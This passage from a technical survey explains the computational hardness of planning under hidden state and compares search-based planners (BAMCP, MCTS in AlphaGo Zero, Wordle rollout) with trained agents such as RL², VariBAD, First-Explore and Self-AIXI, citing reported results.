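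Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues later closed most of this gap in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, which studies what amounts to the same clause game, scored by the expected share of satisfied clauses. They first showed that any problem in PSPACE can take the form of a debate between a skilled player and an opponent who writes random bits, with a referee who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript. They then wrote each of the referee's possible spot checks as a few clauses. If the answer to the original problem is yes, the agent can satisfy every clause whatever the tosses, but if it is no, even the best strategy leaves at least a fixed fraction of the clauses unsatisfied on average. Telling the two cases apart is PSPACE-hard, so the problem stays hard even when the agent is allowed a small constant error.

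The argument for Corollary 1 then carries over to approximate play. Because good and bad play now differ by a constant amount, a sample of games with random tosses is enough to test whether a string gives good play. So if short strings were enough for near-optimal play, the same two classes would be equal. Under a somewhat different assumption about complexity classes, Golowich and colleagues ruled out even strings of quasipolynomial length for near-optimal play in general. Quasipolynomial growth, such as $n^{\log n}$, is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential.

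*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reaches similar conclusions for several other versions of the problem, whether the permitted error is a constant amount or a constant factor. According to *On the Complexity of Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, even a very weak approximation to a blind agent's best strategy is NP-hard to construct.

Someone training a network might settle for the best policy that fits in a network of a given size, even if it falls short of the true optimum. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers a version of this problem, which is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class contained in PSPACE but still far beyond what anyone can solve efficiently in the worst case. Even computing a small policy's exact expected reward is hard, because it means adding up an enormous number of possible outcomes. This matters less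 in practice, since a trainer can estimate the reward by running the policy many times, but there may still be good weights that training never finds.

### Problems with informative observations

The clause game is an extreme case because the observations reveal nothing about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens when every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs about the current state, and let $\mathbb{O}^{\top}b$ and $\mathbb{O}^{\top}b'$ be the probabilities they imply for the next observation. A problem is $\gamma$-observable if, for every such pair,

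$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^{\top}b-\mathbb{O}^{\top}b'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1 ,$$

where the double bars add up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with $\gamma=1/2$. In the clause game, being certain of one clause and being certain of another predict exactly the same observations, so $\gamma$ is zero.

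When $\gamma$ is a positive constant, Golowich and colleagues can find a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, and its description has quasipolynomial length. An agent can act almost optimally using only a window of recent actions and observations, because mistakes about the distant past fade. If it starts from the wrong belief but updates correctly, their bound on the belief's expected error shrinks to at most $1-\gamma^4$ times its previous value at every step. For the half-reliable sensor, the bound halves about every 11 steps.

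The condition has to hold for whole beliefs. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take close to exponential time if the observations only distinguish every pair of individual states. This result relies on a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to satisfy, under which even observable problems have no polynomial-time method.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a weaker condition that is also easier to check. Its method needs only a way to guess the state from the latest observation that is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the chance that at least one of the last 46 guesses was right is over 99%. The agent doesn't know which one, so instead of the full belief state it keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred. Planning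 time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed $\rho$. But with $m$ clauses, no way of guessing the hidden clause can be right with probability above $1/m$ for every possible hidden clause, so $\rho$ shrinks as the formula grows and the guarantee is lost.

Dobson and colleagues divide most earlier tractable cases into problems where the agent can reach only a limited variety of beliefs and problems where the distant past hardly matters. The 20-pull bandit is easy for the first reason, since it has only 8,855 decision states. A trained agent's success on the bandit is therefore weak evidence about what it would do in a problem with neither property.

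### Planning when nothing is hidden

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied problems in which the agent sees the whole state. If the input lists every state, action and transition probability, standard methods find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Chess has too many positions to list, so this doesn't make it easy. But even for problems small enough to list, they proved that planning is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time solutions. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) explains that a fast parallel method for planning would give one for every problem in P, which researchers consider unlikely. Some of the work probably has to be done in sequence, however many processors are available. If every action has only one possible outcome, the problem is much easier to divide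 up, and fast parallel methods exist.

This matters for transformers, which compute in parallel within each layer but have a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single forward pass of a transformer, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Most theorists believe TC<sup>0</sup> is much smaller than P. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer, whatever its weights, can reliably solve arbitrary fully observed planning problems from their descriptions in one pass.

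Like Corollary 1, this result is about growing inputs. A network with a hundred layers can carry out many steps in sequence, which may be enough for the problems it meets. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links, which is the core of planning when each action has only one possible outcome. A language model that writes out its reasoning also gets past the limit of fixed depth, because each added word brings another forward pass.

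Training can get around the limit on fixed depth when a fully observed problem stays the same. The optimal policy is then a table with one action for each state, or for each combination of state and steps remaining if the task has a fixed end. That table is no larger than the problem's description, so training can do the serial work once and the network can store the answers. The limit still applies when the network has to solve a problem it has just been given. Corollary 1 is more restrictive, because for some partially observed problems the optimal policy is too large to store even when the problem never changes.

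### Wordle

Wordle also has a belief state that is easy to compute and decisions that require look-ahead, and its exact optimum is known. The player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, a letter turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it does not appear. The original game had 2,315 possible answers and accepted 12,972 words as guesses. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and Bertsekas, 2022) treats the game as a POMDP whose hidden state is the answer. If all answers are equally likely at the start, the belief state is the list of words that fit the colours so far, each with the same probability, and updating it by Bayes' rule only requires removing the words that each new set of colours rules out.

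*An Exact Solution to Wordle*, by Bertsimas and Paskov, solves the game using the Bellman equation, with this list as the state. There are $2^{2315}$ possible lists, or about $10^{697}$, but play can reach only a tiny fraction of them. The program also dropped a guess once an optimistic estimate showed that it could not beat the best found so far. With $n$ words left, no strategy can average fewer than $2-1/n$ further guesses, because at best the player is right immediately with probability $1/n$ and right on the following guess otherwise. The computation still took days on a 64-core computer. After SALET, the best opening, optimal play needs 3.421 guesses on average and never more than five. According to Bhambri and colleagues, an earlier program by Alex Selby achieved the same scores.

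The best-known simple strategy, which the mathematics video maker Grant Sanderson popularised, is to choose the guess that gives the most information. Suppose that $n$ words remain and a guess would split them into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, one for each pattern of colours. Its expected information in bits is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{n_j}.$$

This rule looks only one guess ahead, but it does not simply maximize immediate reward. Bertsimas and Paskov describe a player who opens with LIGHT and gets four green letters. Suppose the answer must be EIGHT, FIGHT, MIGHT, RIGHT or SIGHT. Trying them one at a time takes three guesses on average. FERMS cannot be the answer, but it contains all five possible first letters and gives a different pattern for each, so the player always finishes in two guesses. The information rule selects FERMS without looking further ahead, because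 FERMS gives 2.32 bits and trying one of the five words gives 0.72.

Bhambri and colleagues compared this rule with rollout, which simulates an existing policy after each possible next action. At each turn, their program took the ten guesses that scored best on information. For each guess, it treated every remaining word in turn as the answer, played the game to the end with the information rule, and averaged the number of guesses. It then made the guess with the lowest average. The table gives the average number of guesses over all 2,315 answers, with SALET as the opening guess. In hard mode, every guess has to reuse the green and yellow letters found so far.

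| Strategy after SALET | Normal mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Most information | 3.6108 | 3.6078 |
| Rollout using the information rule | 3.4345 | 3.5231 |
| Exact optimum | 3.4212 | 3.5084 |

In normal mode, the information rule uses one more guess than optimal play about every five games. Rollout removes 93% of that gap, leaving it one guess behind optimal play about every 75 games. A complete search could improve on rollout by at most 0.4%.

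The information rule scores slightly better in hard mode, where it has fewer words to choose from. An optimal player could not do better in hard mode, because it could follow the same restrictions in normal mode. The rule probably does better because it ignores the chance that a guess is correct. When two words remain, guessing one of them gives one bit of information and takes 1.5 guesses on average. A third word that tells them apart also gives one bit, but then the player always needs two guesses. Hard mode rules out many guesses that could not be the answer. Some of the benefit of rollout may therefore come from making up for this flaw, which a better scoring rule could fix without simulation.

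Other results support this. *Effective Wordle Heuristics* (2024) lists a version of the maximum-information strategy, opening with SOARE, that averages 3.476, only 1.6% above the optimum. In hard mode, Bhambri and colleagues tested a rule that tries to shrink the list of remaining words as fast as possible. Without rollout, it averaged 3.5438, about 1% above the optimum. They also tested a rule that maximises the chance of being right on the next guess if the player then picks a remaining word at random. It averaged 5.8674 without rollout and 3.5352 with it. The average without rollout is oddly high, because the rule, taken literally, picks the guess with the most possible colour patterns, which sounds sensible, but Bhambri and colleagues warn that their version may differ from the original.

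Their comparison also begins after the hardest decision. Every strategy in the table was given SALET as its opening, and proving that SALET is best took an exhaustive calculation. Rollout after CLOUT averages 3.5248 guesses, so a poor opening can add more guesses than all the remaining errors of rollout combined. But good openings are almost tied. Over all 2,315 answers, optimal play needs 7,920 guesses after SALET and 7,923 after REAST. Differences this small explain why earlier programs disagreed about the best first word. When Bertsimas and Paskov changed the values of positions after the third guess by random amounts of up to 0.1%, their program no longer found the exact optimum. With errors of around 10%, some of the resulting strategies could lose.

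The general version of Wordle is NP-hard, according to a proof by Daniel Lokshtanov and Bernardo Subercaseaux that Bertsimas and Paskov cite. But the obstacle in Corollary 1 does not arise, because the only random event is the choice of the answer. The answer and the strategy together determine the whole game, so at most 7,920 different situations can arise under the optimal strategy, which fits in a short table. The same holds for any puzzle in which one item is picked at random from a list and that choice determines all later feedback. In the clause game, the coin tosses continue during play, and each one can double the number of situations the agent has to prepare for.

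A stored table is optimal only for the game it was made for. With a longer list of 3,158 possible answers, *Effective Wordle Heuristics* gives TARSE as the best opening and 3.5526 guesses as the best average. Rollout needs no preparation for a new list. On a six-letter version, Bhambri and colleagues found that it took seconds per puzzle and again clearly improved on the information rule. They also mention an earlier attempt to learn Wordle with two standard reinforcement learning methods, both of which did considerably worse than the information rule. A small table could have held the optimal policy, but training failed to find it.

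## Unknown environments: planners and trained explorers compared

A Wordle player knows the rules and lacks only the answer. A robot in an unfamiliar building may not know what its actions will do, so it has to learn the rules while trying to do well under them. Every experiment takes time or gives up reward, and it helps only if the agent later uses the result.

### Unknown rules as part of the state

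The usual approach treats the rules as one more hidden fact. J. J. Martin worked on this idea in the 1960s, and Duff developed it in the thesis *Optimal Learning* (2002). Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, give a compact version for an agent that can see where it is but doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. Let $\theta$ stand for a complete set of rules and $h$ for the history of states and actions so far. Bayes' rule turns the prior $P(\theta)$ into $P(\theta\mid h)$. The agent then plans in a larger problem whose state is the pair $(s,h)$, where the chance of moving to $s'$ is an average over all the rules that might hold:

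$$P(s'\mid s,h,a)=\int P(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta .$$

The agent can calculate these probabilities even though it does not know the rules, so the Bellman equation applies as before. This larger problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its best policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior.

Suppose a robot is on a floor that is equally likely to be firm or slippery. A forward command moves it 80% of the time on a firm floor and 20% of the time on a slippery one. In the larger problem, the first command works with probability 0.5. If it works, the probability of a firm floor rises to 0.8, so a second command works with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. A planner can calculate this before the robot moves, so it can estimate the value of the information the first command would provide.

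The larger problem is hard to solve because of its size. As in a bandit, the agent can replace the history with counts, which in this case record how often each action in each state led to each next state. A two-armed bandit needs four counts, but a five-by-five grid with four actions needs up to 2,500, and every step changes one of them.

### Planning by sampling possible worlds

Monte Carlo methods avoid going through all these beliefs. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced the approach, in a program called POMCP, for problems with known rules and a hidden state. In the tiger problem, each POMCP simulation would put the tiger behind one door. Guez and colleagues extended the method to unknown rules as BAMCP.

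Before each real action, BAMCP draws one complete set of rules from its current belief and plays out a single imaginary episode under those rules. Starting from the present situation, it moves down a tree of possible futures. At a node with history $h$ that earlier simulations have visited $N(h)$ times, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}} ,$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ in earlier simulations, $N(h,a)$ is the number of times they tried it, and $c$ sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried. The sampled rules then determine the next state. When the simulation goes beyond the existing tree, the program adds a node and continues with a simple default policy until discounting makes further rewards negligible. It adds the result to the averages along the path, discards the sampled rules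 and draws new ones. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average at the root. It updates its belief only after seeing what really happened.

The simulated agent should also learn as it moves down the tree, but BAMCP never explicitly updates a belief there. In 1,000 simulations of the robot, for example, 500 might have a firm floor and 500 a slippery one. After one forward command, about 400 of the first group and 100 of the second reach the node where the robot moved, so 80% of the simulations at that node have a firm floor, as Bayes' rule requires. After a second command, about 320 and 20 of them move again, which is 68% of the 500. BAMCP needs no separate update because each simulation follows the branch that matches what happened in its sampled world, so the mix of worlds at each node already reflects the updated belief.

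The proof requires that the choice of action at a node not depend on the sampled rules. If the program chose "forward" only in worlds with a firm floor, every simulation at the next node would have a firm floor, and the plan would rely on knowledge the real robot lacks. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this requirement in a later use of the method.

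*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) puts the saving at a factor equal to the depth of the search. With 10,000 simulations of 50 steps each, sampling at the root takes about 10,000 draws from the belief and one update, instead of about 500,000 draws and many updates. BAMCP also samples only the parts of the rules that a simulation reaches, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

With unlimited simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal choice. Guez and colleagues checked this on bandits with known answers and found that it converged slowly when two actions were nearly tied. In one such case, the uncertain arm was worth 10.088 in total and the safe arm 10.0836, so the wrong choice would have reduced the total by less than 0.05%. On four larger test problems, BAMCP scored higher than every earlier method they compared. In the maze, it collected 965 points in 20,000 steps,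 against 671 for the best other method they ran and 818 for the best score they took from the literature. They had no Bayes-optimal scores for these problems, so the results do not show how close BAMCP came to optimal. Planning in the maze could take up to 1.5 seconds per step, or more than eight hours over a full run.

They then tried an infinite grid in which each row and each column had its own hidden richness, so one cell gave information about many others. Each belief update required a lengthy approximation, and earlier tree searches would have needed an update at every node. BAMCP did well, and more planning time improved its score. It collected less reward when the researchers swapped the assumptions about rows and columns, because a planner's performance is limited by its prior.

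### Agents trained to explore

A planner needs an explicit prior and a way to sample from the updated belief, whereas meta-training needs only a supply of tasks and produces an agent that acts without searching. The basic method is RL², which two groups introduced independently in 2016. A recurrent network keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the total reward. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues later separated inference from action in *VariBAD* (2019). One network reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a compact description of the task. It learns to do this by predicting state changes and rewards. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy is a network without memory that receives the current state and this distribution.

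On a small grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD scored close to the Bayes-optimal level, and from the third episode it matched an agent that had known the goal from the start. Kuo and colleagues found that plain RL² came close to the optimum on several tasks beyond the standard bandit: three 300-step bandits whose arms switched between good and bad states, three of four versions of the tiger problem, and a cart task in which the agent had to infer from noisy rewards which end of the track was the goal.

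These successes leave out an important kind of task, in which exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later only if the agent reliably uses what it finds. Norman and Clune (2023) studied such tasks in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. In the bandits of Mikulik and colleagues, by contrast, both arms looked equally good at the start, so the agent could explore with its first pull without giving up any expected reward.

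The earlier two-pull bandit is a small example of the problem. The known arm pays 0.55, so pulling it twice earns 1.10. Suppose an agent tries the unknown arm first, switches to the known arm after a failure, and stays with the unknown arm after a success with probability $p$. It earns about $1.05+0.058p$, which beats 1.10 only if $p$ is above 86%. Early in training, a network does not use its discoveries that reliably, so exploring lowers its reward. It therefore learns to stop exploring before it has learned to use what it finds.

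Norman and Clune tested this on three sets of tasks. In the first, a bandit with 100 pulls, one arm always gave 0.5 and the others gave 0 on average, though some gave far more. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moved over a grid seeing only its own coordinates. Each hidden object gave a reward drawn uniformly from −4 to 2, and the agent had ten episodes in the same room. The agent lost 1 point on average for each new object it tried. Only a third of the objects were worth returning to, and those gave 1 point on average, so a discovery had to be used more than three times to make up for the points lost in finding it. In Ray Maze, the agent used distance readings to steer towards three visible sites, each of which had a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gave −1.

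The paper's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One learns only to collect reward in the current episode. The other learns only to produce episodes that help the first do better afterwards, so training doesn't penalize it for giving up reward to explore. After training, a search over a few options decides how many episodes to explore before switching to the first policy. HyperX, one of the comparison methods, gives a bonus for visiting new states, and this bonus shrinks to zero during training. The table gives average total reward.

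| Method | Bandit with a fixed arm | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

Four of the five RL² training runs on the bandit always pulled the safe arm and earned exactly 50. The average implies that the fifth earned about 80. In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place. The best possible score there is at most 0.64, so First-Explore also fell short of the optimum.

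Norman and Clune also ran versions of the first two tasks in which exploring required no sacrifice of reward. When the safe arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² did well, even though the task now offered less reward. The same training method could therefore produce an agent that explores a bandit and remembers the results. This points to the second of the two conditions in the earlier bandit work, that training must reach the optimal policy. VariBAD and HyperX are missing from the bandit results because they did badly even when exploring required no sacrifice. This may be because they were designed for small sets of distinct tasks.

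Thompson sampling keeps an explicit belief and follows a simple rule that isn't Bayes-optimal, yet it scored 123.3, more than twice as much as RL². Unlike RL², it had no training stage in which it could learn to avoid exploring. First-Explore has a related weakness because its exploring policy learns to help only the next attempt, and a series of experiments that are each best for the next attempt may not be the best series overall.

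### What the memory holds

Kuo and colleagues found a different kind of failure in an "oracle bandit" task with six pulls. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gave a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the winner. Pulling the oracle first yields 0.85 less on average than a random guess among the ten. But an agent that then uses the answer collects a total reward of 25.55 before discounting, compared with 14.4 for one that tries the ten arms in turn. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but failed to use the answer consistently, which an observer could not have detected from the first pull alone.

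Kuo and colleagues' other agent solved this task. It resembles VariBAD, with a memory that learns only by predicting the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network that learns from reward. Its compact layer matched the true belief state better than RL²'s did, both on the standard bandit and on the other tasks. RL² had a compact layer of the same width, so the layer's size does not explain the difference. Training the memory on reward as well did not improve the match. After training on oracle bandits whose winning arm was always among the first five, the predicting agent also adapted faster than RL² when the winning arm was among the other five.

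Prediction probably helps because it gives the memory something to learn at every step, even while the policy is still poor. But it does not remove the problem Norman and Clune identified. VariBAD also learns by prediction, and its agent still did not move in Ray Maze. A network can learn to predict only what the agent encounters, so it cannot learn what the sites contain if the agent just spins on the spot.

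These results limit what anyone can infer about an agent's beliefs from its actions. Good scores on a varied set of tasks show that the memory separates the histories that call for different actions, but not that it holds probabilities or merges histories that a Bayesian would treat alike. Sometimes good scores show even less. On a version of the moving tiger problem that they had not trained on, the predicting agents scored about −16, which was close to optimal. But at the discount Kuo and colleagues used, an agent with no belief about the tiger could score −15.7 by listening for 30 steps and never opening a door.

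Bad scores are just as ambiguous. If an RL² agent always pulls the safe arm, its behavior doesn't show what its memory would have recorded if it had tried the others. To find out, a researcher has to feed it histories that its own choices would not produce, or examine the memory directly.

### Search with learned guidance

Training can also be combined with search over beliefs, as *GammaZero* (Mangannavar and Tadepalli, 2026) does for problems with known rules and a hidden state. The program represents the belief as a collection of weighted sample states and turns it into a graph. The graph has nodes for objects, possible actions and every property that is probable enough, such as "rock 1 is good", with the probabilities on the links. A network that accepts graphs of any size learns from near-optimal planners on small problems. It then suggests actions and estimates values for a Monte Carlo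 tree search, much as in the best-known Go programs.

The network can then guide search on problems larger than any in its training. In RockSample, a robot on a grid decides which rocks are worth collecting, using a sensor that gets less accurate with distance. Training used grids of up to 10 by 10 with up to ten rocks, and tests went up to 25 by 25 with 25 rocks. Mangannavar and Tadepalli describe the test problems as two to six times larger, measured by grid area. But a 20-by-20 grid with 20 rocks, which has four times the area of the largest training grid, has about 4,000 times as many possible states.

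In the table, the first number after a problem's name is the grid size (for LightDark, the distance to a light that makes the robot's readings more accurate), and the second is the number of objects. The last column gives the best result from three planners that search without a trained network.

| Test problem | Network with search | Network's policy alone | Best planner without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
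| LightDark (10) | 15.2 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| RockSample (15, 15) | 17.8 | 11.1 | 20.5 |
| RockSample (20, 20) | 10.2 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| RockSample (25, 25) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Object search (8, 6) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Rearrangement (8, 5) | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Search improved on the trained policy in every case except the largest RockSample problem, where the differences were within the margin of error and all the methods ran into time limits. When training and test problems were the same size, the policy alone reached between 45% and 82% of the score with search. (These figures come from Mangannavar and Tadepalli's table; their text gives the range as 60% to 80%.) What the networks learned was also useful on bigger problems, but it did not replace search.

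The scores come from the best of several training configurations, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. The paper also gives identical figures for the RockSample (15, 15) network without search whether it was trained at that size or only on smaller grids, so one set may be a copying error. The graph is not a sufficient statistic, because it records the probability of each property separately. A belief that two rocks are either both good or both bad produces the same graph as a belief that treats them as independent. The search still uses the full sample states, so it can make up for some of the information missing from the graph.

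### Self-AIXI and the case for learning instead of planning

In theory, an agent can learn to behave Bayes-optimally without planning its future actions. The standard of comparison is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes it as the limit of Bayesian planning when the set of possible worlds is the largest that a computer can express. AIXI combines these worlds into a weighted mixture $\xi$, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest value $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$. This value assumes the best possible action at every later step, so computing it requires an exhaustive search of the future. No computer can run AIXI, because even the mixture is incomputable.

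Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second mixture $\zeta$, this time over policies, and updates it by observing its own actions. It then chooses

$$\arg\max_a\; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

the action that would be best now if it behaved afterwards as it expects itself to behave. This is the same one-step improvement that rollout made to a Wordle strategy. The difference is that Self-AIXI learns from each improved choice, so its prediction of itself improves too, and the next step starts from a better policy.

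Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best achievable value, both measured under the mixture $\xi$, shrinks to zero over an endless life. The proof has two parts. If Self-AIXI's own policy is among those in $\zeta$, its predictions of itself become accurate, and the gain still available from changing a single action falls below any small number $\beta$. A lemma then limits the total shortfall to

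$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\alpha=0$, that is $20\beta$. The $\alpha$ comes from an assumption that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". It requires the expected shortfall after the worst next action to be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own next action, where $1+\alpha$ must be less than $1/\gamma$. With this discount, the first shortfall can be only about 5% larger than the second.

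The two-pull bandit shows why some such assumption is needed. If Self-AIXI expects to return to the known arm even after a success on the unknown one, trying the unknown arm looks like a loss, so it never does so and never gets evidence that would correct its prediction of its own actions. RL² had the same problem, but there it arose in training rather than in the agent's predictions. Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption holds except in exotic cases.

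Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions in the original proof unjustified and offer a repair in which Self-AIXI occasionally takes a random action. It then eventually comes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum without having to be "sensible off-policy". Its policy must still be in the mixture of policies it considers possible, which is hard to arrange because the policy itself depends on that mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates Self-AIXI with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. Kim and Lee use these oracles for the same purpose.

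Even an agent that fully converged to AIXI could still do badly in the real environment. Hutter showed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent, including AIXI, can learn to act optimally in every environment. For example, an early experiment may do permanent damage. Stronger guarantees exist for narrower classes, such as fully observed problems in which the agent can always return to any state.

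None of these theorems shows that learning takes less computation than planning. Self-AIXI does not have to find the best action at every future step, but it still has to average over the futures its own behaviour could produce in every possible world, and that average is incomputable for a universal class. Catt and colleagues tested a practical approximation of Self-AIXI that beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two, but it still used Monte Carlo tree search to estimate values.

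The theorems also set no useful limit on how long learning takes. Kim and Lee's paper introduces another agent that predicts its future reward without a model of the environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95, there are two actions, and the agent should end up within 0.1 of the optimum. The proof then allows at most one random action in 2,000 steps, and its guarantee starts only once the error in the agent's predictions has fallen below $10^{-270}$. The agent may do well long before that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Guarantees about an agent that acts forever also don't help in the clause game of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which ends once the players have set every variable.

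## Go: one network with and without search

Self-AIXI improves on its own expected behaviour one step at a time and then learns from the improved choices. DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero as a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It used a similar idea, with an explicit search to find the improvements. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They also measured how well its neural network plays without search, which allows a direct comparison of the same trained network with and without it.

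In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. As in chess, both players see everything, so the only difficulty is choosing a move. The stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore receives the last eight positions, along with the colour to move.

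### How the search works

In one forward pass, the network returns a probability for each possible move, including passing, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1. The value estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The search is a form of MCTS, which grows a tree of positions. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, it stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, called the prior, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions those visits reached. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, always selecting the move with the highest total of

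$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

The second term is an exploration bonus scaled by the constant $c$. BAMCP also gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, but here the prior multiplies the bonus, so most simulations go to moves the network rates as plausible.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the existing tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves from there, and its value serves as the estimate of the game's result. Earlier Monte Carlo programs estimated that value by playing sample games to the end, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the difference as sampling versus generalising. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each move's average. It reverses the value's sign at every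 other move, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, because a move that the search has barely explored may owe its high average to a single mistaken evaluation.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to the moves from some position, and $c=1$. The moves missing from the table share the remaining 0.01 of prior probability and have no visits yet.

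| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Move A has the highest average, but the next simulation tries B because B has had fewer visits relative to its prior. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.62 for this player, B's average rises to 0.08 and the search selects B again. If the value is −0.9, B's average falls to zero, its total drops to 0.15, and the search returns to A.

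A move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.01 at this point. If A's average stays at 0.10, the search needs more than 10,000 simulations before it tries that move. Ignoring unlikely moves lets the program look far ahead with few simulations, but it may never examine a good move if the network gives it a prior near zero.

### Training the network on its own searches

The visits in the table give move probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, compared with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Silver and colleagues report that the search probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, so they trained the network to reproduce the search probabilities.

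To collect examples, AlphaGo Zero played against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games would vary. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, to give every move some chance of a visit. For each position, it recorded the search's probabilities $\pi$ and the eventual result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

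$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The first term is smallest when the value predicts the winner, and the second when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third, with a small constant $k$, discourages large weights.

This is distillation, and it amortises the search, because one forward pass now approximates a result that previously took 1,600. The next round of searches uses the new network's better priors and values, improves on the network again and produces a new training target. AlphaGo Zero repeated this step throughout training, whereas rollout applied it once to a fixed Wordle strategy. A new network was used for self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network.

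After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Ladders, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are easy to follow move by move but hard to judge at a glance. Human beginners soon learn to read them, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late, after much else.

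### What search adds to the finished network

Silver and colleagues entered the network from the longer run in a tournament on its own, simply playing its most probable move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} .$$

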